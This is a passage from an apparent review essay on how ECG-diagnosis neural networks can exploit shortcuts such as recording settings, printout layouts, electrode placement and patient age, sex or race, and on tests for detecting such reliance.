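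Converting the recordings to a common rate removes the stretching but leaves other traces. *Regularized HessELM and Inclined Entropy Measurement for Congestive Heart Failure Prediction* (2019) doubled the rate of the healthy recordings to 256 samples per second by drawing smooth curves between the samples, and left the patients' at 250. Every second sample in a healthy recording therefore had no noise of its own, while every sample in a patient's recording had some. The original heart-failure recorders typically captured frequencies only up to about 40 Hz, so most of what remained above that in the patients' recordings was probably noise, which a doctor would ignore but a network might use.

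The two groups also differed in sex and age. Eleven of the 15 patients were men, but only 5 of the 18 healthy people were. The four women with heart failure were 54 to 63 years old, and none of the healthy women was over 50. Diagnosing heart failure in every man and every woman over 50, without using the ECG, would be right for 28 of the 33 people, or 85%.

This doesn't mean that Porumb's network used the database as a shortcut. According to a European Society of Cardiology commentary on the study, *Artificial intelligence neural network approach detected heart failure from a single heartbeat*, the network correctly classified 97.8% of single heartbeats and 99% of five-minute stretches. Nearly 72% of the heart-failure beats that it misclassified came from one patient. If it had relied only on a trace of the database that all 15 patients' recordings shared, its errors should have been spread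 more evenly. The network probably used the shape of the heartbeat at least in part, unless something was unusual about that one patient's recording.

The commentary, which gives its author's personal view, criticizes the study for having only 15 patients, all with severe disease, and no analysis by patient. These are serious faults, but the commentary does not mention that the patients and the healthy people came from different databases. Porumb and colleagues call their tool "fully transparent" because it identifies the heartbeats and waveforms that distinguish the classes. But a highlighted QRS complex would look the same whether the network had measured its duration or its width in samples.

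A direct test would be to reduce the patients' recordings to 128 samples a second, process them exactly like the healthy ones, and run the trained network again. If it stopped detecting heart failure, it had relied on the recording settings or on detail that the lower rate removes. Recordings of healthy people made on the same equipment as the patients' would be even better.

Other researchers have used the same pair of databases. *CNN and SVM-Based Models for the Detection of Heart Failure* reports an accuracy of 99.31% on 240,000 segments, from a network that needed no pre-processing of the signals. If that means the researchers left the sampling rates unequal, the stretching alone could explain much of that accuracy. *A Hybrid Deep Learning Approach for ECG-Based Arrhythmia Classification* adds a third database for arrhythmias, so each of its three groups comes from a different database.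 Cross-validation cannot reveal the problem in such data, for the same reason as in Charleston.

### Printed ECGs

Many hospitals keep ECGs only on paper, and some researchers train networks on pictures of the printouts. These pictures contain further clues, such as the colour of the grid, the order of the leads, the typeface and the size of the image.

*ECG Images dataset of Cardiac and COVID-19 Patients* (Khan, Hussain and Malik, 2021) describes the best-known example, a public set of 1,937 images from Pakistan assembled early in the COVID-19 pandemic. It contains 250 images from patients with COVID-19 and 859 from people with normal hearts. The rest come from patients with a heart attack, a past heart attack or an abnormal heartbeat. Staff collected the COVID-19 images in an isolation unit and the heart-attack images in a cardiac care unit. The normal group were visitors and people accompanying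 patients, and the other two groups were outpatients. Where an image was recorded therefore predicts its label almost perfectly, much as the room did in Charleston, although all the machines were from the same series.

In *Detecting COVID-19 from digitized ECG printouts using 1D convolutional neural networks*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2022) found four report templates among the printouts, with different grids, image sizes and calibration pulses. The printed settings also showed two filters, one that kept frequencies from 0.67 to 25 Hz and one that kept 0.5 to 100 Hz with a notch at 50 Hz. The images ranged from 952 × 1,232 to 2,213 × 1,572 pixels, according to *An Intelligent ECG-Based Tool for Diagnosing COVID-19 via Ensemble Deep Learning Techniques*.

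These differences become a shortcut only if they correlate with the diagnoses. For COVID-19, nobody seems to have published a count of templates by class, but there is some evidence of a correlation for heart attacks. A study by Hasan and colleagues sorted ECG printouts into the four other categories in Khan's set with an accuracy of up to 99.29%. *ECG Analysis to Predict Cardiovascular Diseases*, a European Society of Cardiology commentary on that study, draws on the raw images and suggests that the network may have distinguished current from past heart attacks by technical differences. Some images had a filter limit of 100 Hz and others 25 Hz, and the leads were arranged differently on the page. Several patients in both groups showed the typical signs of a current heart attack, so the ECG itself should not have separated the groups so well.

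This was found by examining the data rather than a heat map. A heat map could show that a network used the margins or the lead labels. It would help much less with the filter, because the filter changes the traces, where a cardiologist would expect the network to look.

Several teams trained networks directly on the COVID-19 images; *COV-ECGNET* trained six. Nguyen and colleagues tried to remove the layout by tracing each curve, discarding the background, and converting the result to a signal with 200 samples a second. A network trained on these signals distinguished COVID-19 from normal ECGs with an accuracy of 98.42%, compared with 77% for calling every ECG normal. They chose the best version of each network by its score on the test set, so the result is somewhat optimistic.

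This is good evidence that a network can separate the groups without the printed layout, but weak evidence that COVID-19 has a recognisable ECG. Tracing the curve removes the grid but keeps the effect of the filter, so rounded R waves in one group would still identify it. One group was also ill enough to be in an isolation unit while the other was well enough to visit, so the network could also have used a faster heartbeat from fever.

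*A Wearable ECG Device for Differentiating Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* (2026) addresses a similar problem more directly. The device is meant to distinguish an inherited thickening of the heart muscle from thickening caused by other conditions. The researchers had paper printouts with 2.5 seconds per lead for the inherited disease, but ten-second digital recordings for the other group. They degraded the digital recordings to imitate scanning, partly by adding noise with a hundredth of the signal's power, and processed them again. The frequency content between 1 and 40 Hz barely changed, and they concluded that real differences between the hearts drove their results.

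Altering one group to resemble the other is a sensible test, but this one covers only the flaws that the researchers thought to simulate. It shows that simulated scanning changes the digital recordings little, but it does not establish that the altered recordings match the real printouts. A more convincing test would have been to print some of the digital recordings, scan the printouts and run the scans through the classifier.

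### Balancing the machines

If researchers know which machine made each recording, they can balance the data so that the machine no longer predicts the label. In the 80/20 example, with 100 cases and 100 controls, they could keep 20 cases and 20 controls from each machine, which discards 120 of the 200 recordings. They could instead keep every recording and count each control from machine A and each case from machine B four times, but the result would then depend heavily on those 40 recordings and any oddities among them.

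Balancing by cohort is safer than balancing by make of machine, because it also covers whatever unknown differences Mørch-Pedersen's network detected. But even with equal numbers of cases, the patients may not be equally ill. If machine A is in an emergency department, its cases may be more severe than machine B's, and a network trained on balanced data can still perform differently on the two. Balancing also discards information that is sometimes valid, because a patient in an emergency department is more likely to be having a heart attack.

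Giving all the recordings the same sampling rate and filter is easier and doesn't require knowing which machine made each one. But every recording then has to be reduced to the quality of the poorest. If some machines removed frequencies above 25 Hz, researchers would have to remove them from every ECG, losing fine detail of the QRS complex that may help with the diagnosis.

Researchers can also measure performance separately for each machine without changing the training data, as Gustafsson and colleagues did for their detector of blocked arteries. In the 80/20 example, the network that only identifies the machine would drop from an AUC of 0.80 to 0.50 within either machine's recordings. Real differences between hospitals affect this test less than they affect a test at a new site, because the cases and controls come from the same place. But the test needs enough cases and controls from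 each machine. In the two PhysioNet databases, patients and healthy people were never recorded at the same settings, so both balancing and this test would require new recordings.

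## Where the electrodes were placed

Moving the electrodes can make an ECG look quite different, even with the same heart and the same machine. Staff sometimes choose the positions according to the disease they suspect, so placement can predict the diagnosis, much as the recording machine can. Researchers have measured how misplaced electrodes change a network's output, but there seems to be no published test of whether a diagnostic network relied on placement to predict the label.

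### Swapped electrodes

The effect of swapping two electrodes follows from the lead equations, as given by Krasteva, Jekova and Schmid (2019), in *Simulating Arbitrary Electrode Reversals in Standard 12-Lead ECG*. If $R$, $L$ and $F$ are the voltages at the right arm, left arm and left leg, and $C_k$ is the voltage at chest electrode $k$, then

$$\text{I} = L - R,\qquad \text{II} = F - R,\qquad \text{III} = F - L,\qquad V_k = C_k - \frac{L+R+F}{3}$$

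If someone attaches the two arm electrodes to the wrong arms, $L$ and $R$ change places in every formula:

$$\text{I}' = R - L = -\text{I},\qquad \text{II}' = F - L = \text{III},\qquad \text{III}' = F - R = \text{II},\qquad V_k' = V_k$$

Swapping the two arm electrodes turns lead I upside down and exchanges lead II with lead III and aVR with aVL. The chest leads don't change, because they are measured against the average of the three limb voltages, which stays the same. The inverted T waves in leads I and aVL can look like a heart attack in the side wall of the left ventricle. The swap destroys no information, so software can undo it exactly once it has been identified.

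Swapping a limb electrode with a chest electrode does more damage. In the European colour scheme, the cables for the left arm and the second chest electrode are both yellow. Exchanging them changes the limb average, and every other chest lead shifts as a result:

$$V_k' = V_k - \frac{C_2 - L}{3}\qquad (k \neq 2)$$

Krasteva and colleagues cite electrode-swap rates of 0.4% in ordinary clinical settings and 4% in intensive care. Software often misses these swaps. At the hospital studied in *A Study of the Frequency of Lead Reversal*, the machine's automatic reading recognised none of the misplacements that human readers had agreed on. *Detecting and Correcting Electrocardiogram Limb-Lead Electrode Swapping via Deep Learning*, by Pandey, Reyna and colleagues, proposes a network to find and correct swaps. *Practical intelligent diagnostic algorithm for wearable 12-lead ECG via self-supervised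 learning* describes a wearable system that also runs a correcting network before the diagnostic one. Its developers say that reversed leads and poor contact severely reduce the diagnostic network's performance.

Electrode swaps are ten times as common in intensive care as in ordinary clinics, so a swap could indicate how ill a patient is, but swaps are too rare to help a network much. If all the cases came from intensive care and all the controls from ordinary clinics, a network that flagged every swapped recording and nothing else would have a sensitivity of 4%, a specificity of 99.6% and an AUC of only 0.52.

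### Electrodes in a different position

Displaced electrodes are a more likely source of shortcuts, because staff may displace them in a whole group of patients. Electrodes V1 and V2 belong on either side of the breastbone, between the fourth and fifth ribs. In *Reliable Deep Learning–Based Detection of Misplaced Chest Electrodes During Electrocardiogram Recording* (2021), Rjoob, Bond and colleagues trained a network to recognise when these two electrodes were too high. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 60% for physicians. The trace therefore contains information about electrode height that doctors often miss.

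Smaller shifts are hard to avoid. In *Intra- and interpersonal variation in body surface potentials of healthy subjects*, researchers used 3D pictures to return the electrodes to the same places for a second recording, but the height of the R wave still fell by up to 0.63 millivolts at one position and rose by up to 0.33 at another. In simulations from *Quantifying variabilities in cardiac digital twin models of the electrocardiogram* (2024), displacement mainly affected the R wave, especially in the chest leads, and left the overall shape of most leads intact.

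Staff also move the limb electrodes on purpose. During an exercise test, moving arms and legs would disturb the signal, so staff use the Mason-Likar arrangement, which puts these electrodes on the trunk. In the Brazilian exercise-testing guideline, *Diretriz Brasileira de Ergometria em População Adulta* (2024), the arm electrodes go near the shoulders and the leg electrodes go at the top of the hip bones. Continuous monitoring often uses trunk electrodes too. These traces differ from standard ones, and exchanging leads cannot correct them, because the machine never measured the voltages at the wrists and ankles. If the cases were monitored patients and the controls were outpatients, a network could use the difference in traces to tell the groups apart.

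*The effect of precordial lead displacement on ECG morphology* notes that the heart's position in the chest varies from person to person, so even correctly placed electrodes are not at the same distance from every heart. Staff may also place some chest electrodes lower in women, below the breast, which makes placement a possible clue to a patient's sex. A network that appears to use either placement or anatomy may therefore be partly using the other.

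### Brugada syndrome and high chest leads

Brugada syndrome is the most obvious case in which a model could predict the label from electrode placement. This inherited disorder can cause sudden death, often in people with no earlier symptoms. Its main sign is a raised ST segment in leads V1 to V3. According to the review *Beyond the type 1 pattern*, only the type 1 pattern, in which the raised segment has a "coved" shape, confirms the diagnosis. The abnormal signals come from the right ventricular outflow tract, at the top of the right ventricle. Doctors who suspect the syndrome move V1 and V2 up to the second intercostal space, closer to this region, as *Alternative Lead ECG Placements* describes.

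In *Brugada ECG Variability by Electrode Placement*, Kayyali, Mincholé and colleagues built a computer model of one patient's heart and chest and placed a grid of virtual electrodes on it. With V2 in the fourth intercostal space, the model produced a "saddleback" (type 2) pattern, which doesn't confirm Brugada syndrome. With V2 one space higher, the same model produced a nearly type 1 pattern.

Placing the leads high is good practice when looking for Brugada syndrome, but it becomes a confounder if patients with suspected Brugada are recorded this way and the controls come from routine ECGs. In the worst case, every patient with the syndrome has high leads and no control does. A network that recognised only lead height, as reliably as Rjoob's did, would then diagnose Brugada syndrome with 93% accuracy.

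Melo, Ciconte and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning unmasks the ECG signature of Brugada syndrome*, avoided this problem. Their cases and controls were all patients with suspected Brugada syndrome at the same hospital, and the controls had tested negative with ajmaline, a drug that brings out the type 1 pattern. Staff placed the six chest electrodes in the same unusual arrangement on everyone, in pairs beside the breastbone in the second, third and fourth spaces between the ribs. Deliberate differences in electrode height therefore cannot explain the results. The network reached an AUC of 0.912 on 1,154 patients, each tested by networks trained without that patient's data, and 0.934 on 370 others recorded on a different make of machine.

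The network is probably still sensitive to electrode placement. The input it receives as V6 comes from the left edge of the breastbone, where V2 normally goes. In an ordinary ECG, V6 comes from the side of the chest, and the other five chest inputs would also come from different places than the network normally receives them from. Melo and colleagues expect their method to work with all current ECG machines. That may be true of the machines, but their second test used the same electrode arrangement, so it didn't check whether the method works on ordinary ECGs.

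Other Brugada datasets offer less protection against shortcuts based on electrode position. Liao, Bokhari and colleagues (2022) trained a network on both standard and high chest leads. Mixing the two prevents such a shortcut only if the proportions are the same in cases and controls. *Brugada-HUCA* (Costa Cortez and Garcia Iglesias, 2026) describes a public dataset of 76 cases and 287 controls, some from assessments for suspected Brugada syndrome and others from routine screening. The paper calls the recordings standard 12-lead ECGs, but the data file has no field for electrode position, so users cannot check whether it differed between the groups.

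*Brugada Detection from 12-Lead ECG Using a Multi-Scale Hybrid Transformer with Explainability* reports a network, apparently trained on this dataset, with a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 92%. If electrode height had separated the groups perfectly, the network should probably have found more than two-thirds of the cases. This is only weak evidence against a strong placement shortcut, because the network had few cases to learn from.

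### Why a heat map would look reassuring

Grad-CAM maps for that network highlighted the ST segment, particularly in V1 and V2. Cardiologists look there too, but raising the electrodes changes the same part of the trace in the same leads. A displaced electrode alters every beat in its lead, so it leaves no isolated mark like the planted plateau in the PTB-XL experiment.

Saleh, Hadadi and colleagues (2026) checked their maps more thoroughly in *AI-ECG classification for Brugada syndrome*. They trained a network on ECGs from Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai and used SHAP, an attribution method that compares each recording with a set of reference recordings. V1 was among the three most influential leads in 89% of Brugada recordings, and V2 in 60%. Hiding these two leads changed the predictions most. This is good evidence that the network relied on V1 and V2, but it would have relied on them whether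 it was detecting signs of the disease or the height of the electrodes.

Their test on outside recordings is more informative. The network wrongly flagged 2% of the controls at Zhongshan, but 26% of 611 recordings from an American hospital that showed conditions resembling Brugada syndrome. The American set was harder, since two-thirds of the Zhongshan controls were normal ECGs. But for right bundle branch block, a conduction delay found in both sets, the network wrongly flagged 29% of recordings at the American hospital and at most about 6% at Zhongshan. The 6% assumes that every false alarm at Zhongshan was a patient with the block.

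The hospitals must therefore have differed in something other than their mix of conditions, and that was probably not electrode height. If the network had learned to associate high leads with Brugada syndrome, American patients with standard leads should have looked less like cases rather than more like them.

A relevance map could still give a hint that a model relies on electrode placement. High placement often turns the P wave negative in V1 and V2, and the P wave is not a defining sign of Brugada syndrome. Strong relevance on the P wave in those leads would be a reason to investigate placement, though a lack of relevance there would prove little.

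### Moving the electrodes and running the network again

Hamada, Amemiya and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Variability and Influence of Measurement Conditions of AI‐Based Atrial Fibrillation Risk*, tested a commercial ECG machine with different electrode positions. The machine's built-in network analyzes a normal rhythm for signs of past atrial fibrillation and reports the risk at one of four levels. They stuck 26 electrodes on each of 30 people at the start, then switched the cables between them to record from the standard positions, with the chest electrodes one intercostal space too high or too low, and with the limb electrodes on the trunk. They repeated the standard recording about 15 minutes after the first.

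The table compares each condition with the first standard recording, using the paper's results for individual participants.

| Condition | Changed by two or three levels, of 30 | Risk level rose | Risk level fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard positions, repeated | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Chest electrodes too high | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Chest electrodes too low | 7 | 11 | 8 |
| Left-leg electrode on trunk | 5 | 10 | 7 |
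| All four limb electrodes on trunk | 1 | 7 | 8 |

Hamada and colleagues conclude that moving the chest electrodes affects the estimated risk. Their data support this only weakly, because repeating the recording changed the result almost as often. Six people had a large change only with low chest electrodes, and three had one only on the repeat. If placement made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time. The result for the left-leg electrode also looks like chance, since moving all four limb electrodes included the same move and produced only one large change.

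If the network had learned that trunk electrodes indicate atrial fibrillation, perhaps because monitored patients more often have it, moving the electrodes to the trunk should have raised most people's predicted risk. The move raised it in seven people and lowered it in eight. Placing the chest electrodes high had no consistent effect either. The experiment gives no sign of a strong placement shortcut, though with only 30 people and four risk levels, it could have missed a modest effect.

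*LVCG* (2026) reports a simulated test on a much larger scale. Its method represents the heart's activity as a single electrical vector moving in three dimensions, and treats each lead as a view of that vector from a fixed direction. The researchers simulated misplacement by adding random errors to these directions or rotating them all together, then measured average performance across six classification tasks. The method tolerated moderate distortions, but the researchers caution that they did not test it on recordings from electrodes that were actually misplaced. Rotating all the leads together is also very different from placing two chest electrodes a rib too high.

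Both experiments measured sensitivity to placement rather than reliance on it as a clue to the label.

### A test for reliance

To show that a network relies on electrode position, researchers would need to train two networks on the same patients. In one training set, the Brugada cases would be recorded with high leads and the controls with standard leads. In the other, half of each group would be recorded with high leads and half with standard leads. The researchers would then test both networks on new controls, each recorded with both placements.

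If raising the electrodes caused many more false alarms in the first network than in the second, the first must have learned to use electrode placement. The second network is needed for comparison because raising the electrodes can make even a healthy person's trace look more like Brugada syndrome, so some extra false alarms would not be due to a shortcut.

Melo's electrode arrangement suits this experiment because it recorded the second and fourth spaces on both sides of the breastbone at the same time. Each patient therefore has high and standard versions of V1 and V2 from the same heartbeats. The team has released anonymised data, which may be enough to run the experiment without new recordings. This would show whether a network learns the shortcut when the data allow it. Researchers could also check whether an existing Brugada network had learned it by running that network on the same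 pairs and comparing its extra false alarms with those of the balanced network.

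## Age, sex and race read from the ECG

Neural networks can estimate a patient's age and sex from an ECG, and can to some extent tell racial groups apart. Most heart disease becomes more common with age, so a network trained to detect disease could score well partly by recognising older patients. Relying on age is harder to call a mistake than relying on signs of a noisy room or an old machine, because age affects a patient's risk.

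### What networks can read

The largest of these studies is *Age and Sex Estimation Using Artificial Intelligence From Standard 12-Lead ECGs* (Attia, Friedman and colleagues, 2019). It developed two networks on ECGs from 499,727 Mayo Clinic patients and tested them on ECGs from 275,056 others. The network for sex was right 90.4% of the time and had an AUC of 0.97. The network for age was off by 6.9 years on average. Guessing the average age for every patient would have been off by about 13 years on average, if ages roughly followed a bell curve.

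All these recordings came from one make of machine, so differences between makes can't explain the result. A network described in *Electrocardiographic sex index*, trained at Wake Forest, had an AUC for sex of 0.947 on patients there and 0.916 on outside data from PhysioNet. Because its performance fell only slightly, it probably relied mainly on differences between the patients.

Attia and colleagues tried five ordinary measurements one at a time, and none performed nearly as well as the network. The best, QRS duration, had an AUC of 0.68. The network must combine many small differences, but the researchers could not say which ones. They point to sex hormones, which affect the ECG. The network for sex was right for 93% of patients under 45 and 89% of those over 55. This drop might reflect hormonal changes in later life, though older patients also have more heart disease.

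Results in children also fit the hormone explanation. *Artificial Intelligence Enhanced Electrocardiogram Analysis for Age and Sex Classification in Youth* used 29,408 normal ECGs from patients aged one day to 21 years, with a separate model for each age group. The AUC for sex was as low as 0.61 in younger children and as high as 0.96 in teenagers and young adults. Mayo Clinic's *Predicting biological sex across pediatric development with AI-enabled ECG assistance* (2026) describes a multicentre study that also treats the ECG signs of sex as changing while children develop.

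But puberty also changes the chest, which may affect where staff place some electrodes. A network could use either difference. Training a network on the limb leads alone would help separate these explanations, because breast tissue and chest electrode position should hardly affect those leads.

It is less clear what a network uses to recognise race. Noseworthy, Attia and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing and Mitigating Bias in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, trained a network to sort ECGs into five racial and ethnic groups. The AUC was 0.84 for Black patients and 0.76 for non-Hispanic white patients. If the groups also differed in age or illness, the network could have used those differences. Networks seem to have done this with ultrasound videos of the heart in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*. They estimated age and sex accurately, including at other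 institutions, but were worse at predicting race, and experiments suggested that they predicted it by recognising known confounders.

### How much age alone can achieve

Suppose that patients with a disease are 70 years old on average and controls are 60, and that ages in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 years. If we pick one case and one control at random, the case will be 10 years older on average. The standard deviation of this difference is √2 × 10, or about 14 years, because the variances of the two groups add. The chance that the case is the older of the two is therefore

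$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the age gap in standard deviations, which is 1 in this example, and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. The resulting AUC is about 0.76. Ranking the patients by age alone, without using their ECGs, would give the same AUC.

A network has to estimate age from the trace. If its estimates were as accurate as those of Attia's network, and its errors were unrelated to the disease, estimated age alone would separate cases from controls with an AUC of about 0.69. But the errors probably are related to disease. Among 100 patients with ECGs spanning at least two decades, Attia and colleagues found that weak pumping function, high blood pressure and coronary disease were more common in those whose estimated age exceeded their real age by more than seven years. If a network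 overestimates the age of people with heart disease, the AUC will be higher than 0.69.

A real network combines age with signs of disease. If the two are independent within each group, both follow bell curves, and the network combines them in the best possible way, their squared gaps add:

$$d_{\text{total}}^2 = d_{\text{age}}^2 + d_{\text{signs}}^2$$

The table uses this rule to estimate how much of a network's AUC would remain without age. The estimates assume the same ten-year gap and a network that has access to each patient's exact age, so they show the worst case.

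| AUC with age | AUC from signs of disease alone |
|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 0.95 | 0.93 |

A network with an AUC of 0.80 on such data might be fairly poor at detecting the disease itself. If the AUC is 0.95, age can have contributed very little to it.

### Baselines and matched controls

The easiest check is to train a simple model on age and sex alone and see how much better the ECG network does. Few studies in this field make that comparison easy to find, but the published patient numbers are sometimes enough to work it out.

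Kaur, Hughes and colleagues (2023), in *Race, Sex and Age Disparities in the Performance of ECG Deep Learning*, trained a network to predict heart failure within five years. Their data covered 290,252 patients at Stanford, of whom 50,956 developed heart failure. The share who did rose from 8.7% among patients under 40 to 35.6% among those over 80. Ranking the patients by the paper's four age bands alone gives an AUC of about 0.64. The network's AUC was 0.77 in men and 0.78 in women.

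By the rule above, signs other than age would give an AUC of about 0.75. A baseline using exact ages would be slightly stronger than one using four age bands, but age still seems to have added only a few hundredths to the overall AUC.

The overall AUC of 0.78 greatly overstates how much the network would help a doctor decide which of two 85-year-olds needs closer follow-up. About 70% of the pairs of a case and a control come from different age bands, and the case is older in seven out of ten of those pairs, so age can help rank them. Among patients over 80, where age can help much less, the network's AUC was only 0.66.

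Researchers can also match controls to cases by age and sex. Graf and colleagues did this when they tested a network for atrial fibrillation, and its AUC was still 0.85 in patients without a pacemaker. Testing within narrow age groups has a similar effect. In *Deep learning algorithm for detection of acute heart failure*, a combination of several networks had an AUC of 0.997 in both men and women, and 0.995 among patients in their sixties, so age can't explain much of its performance. An AUC so close to 1 is still a good reason to look for other confounders, such as differences in where staff recorded the cases and the controls.

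A fall in AUC on matched controls gives only a rough idea of how much a network relied on age. Older controls have more heart disease of other kinds, so they are harder to distinguish from the cases even for a network that does not use age. A network trained on unmatched data will also keep using age when it no longer helps, which adds noise to its scores. Retraining on matched patients removes this noise, but the older controls are still harder to distinguish from the cases.

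Some researchers add age and sex to the network's input and check whether performance improves. Kaur and colleagues found no significant improvement. Attia and colleagues mention the same result for detecting weak pumping function, and suggest that the ECG already accounts for both. This is plausible, but we would see the same result if age added no information beyond the signs of disease. The test therefore can't replace a comparison with an age-and-sex baseline.

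### Is age a shortcut or evidence?

A network that ignored age would estimate risk less accurately, and the age it estimates from the ECG may be more useful than the date of birth. One of Attia's patients had several heart attacks, and his estimated age rose well above his real age. At 54 he received the heart of a 16-year-old donor, and the estimate fell to 50. It fell again after he lost weight and no longer needed drugs for diabetes and high blood pressure.

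One patient is weak evidence, but larger studies support the same conclusion. *A New Biomarker of Aging Derived From Electrocardiograms Improves Risk Prediction* applied Attia's network to 7,780 people in the Norwegian Tromsø study and found that the estimated age improved predictions of who would develop cardiovascular disease. The age estimated from an ECG therefore partly reflects the heart's condition, so treating it purely as a shortcut would discard evidence of disease.

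I think the objections are stronger when the network is meant to add to what the doctor already knows. If its score depends on the patient's age, a doctor who also considers age counts it twice.

In the example above, the odds of disease rise by about 10% for every year of age. Age alone would cut a 45-year-old's odds to about a seventh, and counting age twice would cut them to about a fiftieth.

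How strongly age is linked to disease also depends on how researchers chose their patients. In the example, the odds of disease are about 55 times as high for an 85-year-old as for a 45-year-old with the same signs. At Stanford, they were only about six times as high for patients over 80 as for those under 40. If researchers created part of an age gap by recruiting younger controls, their network would exaggerate the effect of age when used in the clinic, missing disease in young patients and raising false alarms in old ones. Brown and colleagues call it stereotyping when a model gives an attribute too much weight at the expense of more direct evidence.

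It is therefore reasonable for the network to use age if the link between age and the outcome is as strong in the clinic as in the training data, and if nobody adds age to the score again. Both conditions depend on where and how the network is used, so testing the network alone can't show whether they hold.

Brown and colleagues treat race as a social category, so they regard almost any use of it in a diagnosis as a likely shortcut. But Kaur and colleagues cite harmless ECG patterns that are more common in Black patients, including flattened ST segments in young Black women. A network that could not take race into account might mistake such a pattern for disease.

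### Performance gaps between groups

The fall in AUC from 0.80 in Stanford patients under 40 to 0.66 in those over 80 is not unusual. The review *Artificial intelligence bias in the prediction and detection of cardiovascular disease* describes a network for valve disease, tested on 77,163 patients, whose AUC was 0.81 at ages 18 to 60 and 0.73 at 81 and over.

A gap like this doesn't show that a network uses age as a shortcut. Kaur and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the ECGs of healthy and diseased hearts differ more clearly in younger people. The width of the age bands may also contribute. The youngest Stanford band spans 40 years, so age can still help rank patients within it, while the oldest band is probably much narrower.

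AUC within an age band is also a poor way to detect an age shortcut, because age raises or lowers everyone's score in the band by a similar amount. The shortcut would show up more clearly at a fixed threshold, as missed cases among the young and false alarms among the old. If the Stanford network had scored older people too high for their actual risk, their best threshold should have been higher than everyone else's. Kaur and colleagues found the threshold with the best F1 score for each combination of race, sex and age band. For the groups over 80, it ranged from 0.10 to 0.20, no higher than the best threshold for the whole population, 0.20. This is weak evidence that the network did not give age too much weight.

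The AUC did not differ significantly between racial groups overall, but it did among patients under 40. In that age group it was 0.69 for Black patients and between 0.80 and 0.82 for the other three groups. Most of the difference came from women. The estimate for young Black women is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.62 to 0.77, because only 61 of the 713 in the test set developed heart failure.

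The team tried several remedies:

- Training on equal numbers of patients from each racial group did not remove the gap.
- Separate networks for each group did no better. A network trained only on Black patients cannot learn to use race as a shortcut, since race is the same for all of them, so this result counts against a race shortcut as the cause. But Black patients made up only 4% of the cohort, and having so little training data could have cancelled out any benefit.
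- Adding race, age and sex to the input narrowed the gap among young patients, partly by making predictions worse for the other groups.
- Lowering the threshold for young Black women from 0.20 to 0.15 raised sensitivity by 21 percentage points, which is about 13 more of the 61 cases. The researchers appear to have chosen the thresholds on the same patients they used to measure the benefit, so it may be smaller in new patients.

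The simplest explanation is that the network saw too few young Black women to learn which ECG patterns are harmless in them. That would be a different problem from using a patient's age, sex and race to predict disease.

Noseworthy and colleagues found no such gap in a network that detects a weak left ventricle. Its AUC was 0.931 in white patients and between 0.937 and 0.961 in the other four groups, although 96.2% of the patients used to develop it were non-Hispanic white. The team then trained a network on white patients only, which could not have learned to use race. It still reached an AUC of at least 0.930 in every group, so race was evidently unnecessary for this task. However, the smaller groups had only 223 to 651 patients each, and the researchers did not break these results down by age, so a gap confined to young Black women could have gone unnoticed. Hsieh, Agrawal and colleagues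 (2026), in *Artificial intelligence electrocardiography for left ventricular systolic dysfunction demonstrates preserved performance*, also reported that performance held up when the training data were demographically unbalanced.

Some reported gaps between groups do not measure performance. The review says that the valve-disease network did worse in Black patients, citing a detected prevalence of 4.4%, compared with 10% in white patients. Those figures do not show whether the network missed more cases in Black patients unless we also know how many patients in each group had valve disease.

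### Shortcut testing

Brown and colleagues designed shortcut testing to determine whether a network that encodes an attribute, and performs unequally across groups defined by it, is using that attribute as a shortcut. They vary how strongly the network encodes the attribute and check whether the performance gap changes too.

During training, they take the corrections sent back from the added age output and multiply them by a chosen factor before applying them to the shared layers. A positive factor makes the shared layers keep more information about age, a negative one makes them discard it, and zero leaves an ordinary disease network. They trained the 125 chest X-ray networks described earlier by using 25 factors, with five random starting points for each.

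A probe trained to predict age from a network's last layer shows how much age information the network kept, with lower error meaning more information. In the X-ray data, a network trained only to predict age was off by 6.4 years, and always guessing the average was off by 13.6. The probe on the ordinary pleural effusion network was off by 11.9 years, so that network encoded some age information without having been trained to.

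They then measure the performance gap. For patients with the disease, they fit a logistic curve relating age to the chance that the network flags the patient, and they fit another for patients without the disease. If the slopes of these curves are $\beta_1$ and $\beta_0$, the gap is

$$s = \frac{|\beta_1| + |\beta_0|}{2}$$

A value of zero means that error rates do not rise or fall steadily with age. A value of 0.02 means that the odds of being flagged change by about 22% per decade of age, although Brown and colleagues describe this as a change in performance.

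Finally, they discard networks with an AUC below 0.8 and calculate the rank correlation between how much age information each remaining network encodes and the size of its gap. If networks that encode more age information consistently have larger gaps, age is at least partly responsible. If the gap stays the same, as it did for acne, the cause is probably something else, such as a disease that looks different in older people, less accurate labels for some groups, or poorer data.

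Ordinary performance figures can't replace this test, as the deliberately skewed X-ray data show. Skewing the ages raised the average AUC from 0.882 to 0.901 but also made the gap between ages much larger, so a developer who looked only at the AUC would have preferred the skewed version. Training the networks to discard age roughly halved that gap and lowered performance only slightly.

The method also found a shortcut involving race in networks that detect an enlarged heart on X-rays, with a correlation of 0.47 between how strongly a network encoded race and how unfair it was. Some networks were fairer than the ordinary one and performed just as well, so using race brought no benefit.

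No one seems to have published this test on an ECG network. The Stanford heart-failure network would be a good candidate because its performance varies so much with age. But age and heart disease change many of the same waves, so training a network to discard age could also make it discard signs of disease. A fall in performance would then not prove that age itself had been useful. Small groups are another difficulty. With 61 cases among young Black women, the gap could vary so much by chance from one network to the next that any correlation would be unreliable.

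### Why a heat map rarely isolates age or sex

No part of an ECG reflects age alone. Kaur and colleagues show the recording of a woman over 80 who received a high risk score but did not develop heart failure. Her ECG had low voltages and flat T waves, which they describe as typical at that age. A heat map that highlighted her T waves would look the same whether the network had used them as a sign of heart failure or of old age.

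Sex is just as hard to isolate, because no single measurement distinguishes men from women well. A network has to combine small differences from several waves, and a map would spread the influence over all of them. Cardiologists examine the same waves for disease, so the map would probably look reassuring. Comparing maps from an age network, a sex network and a disease network on the same recordings would test how much such maps reveal. If the maps were similar, they could not show which of the three features the disease network was using.

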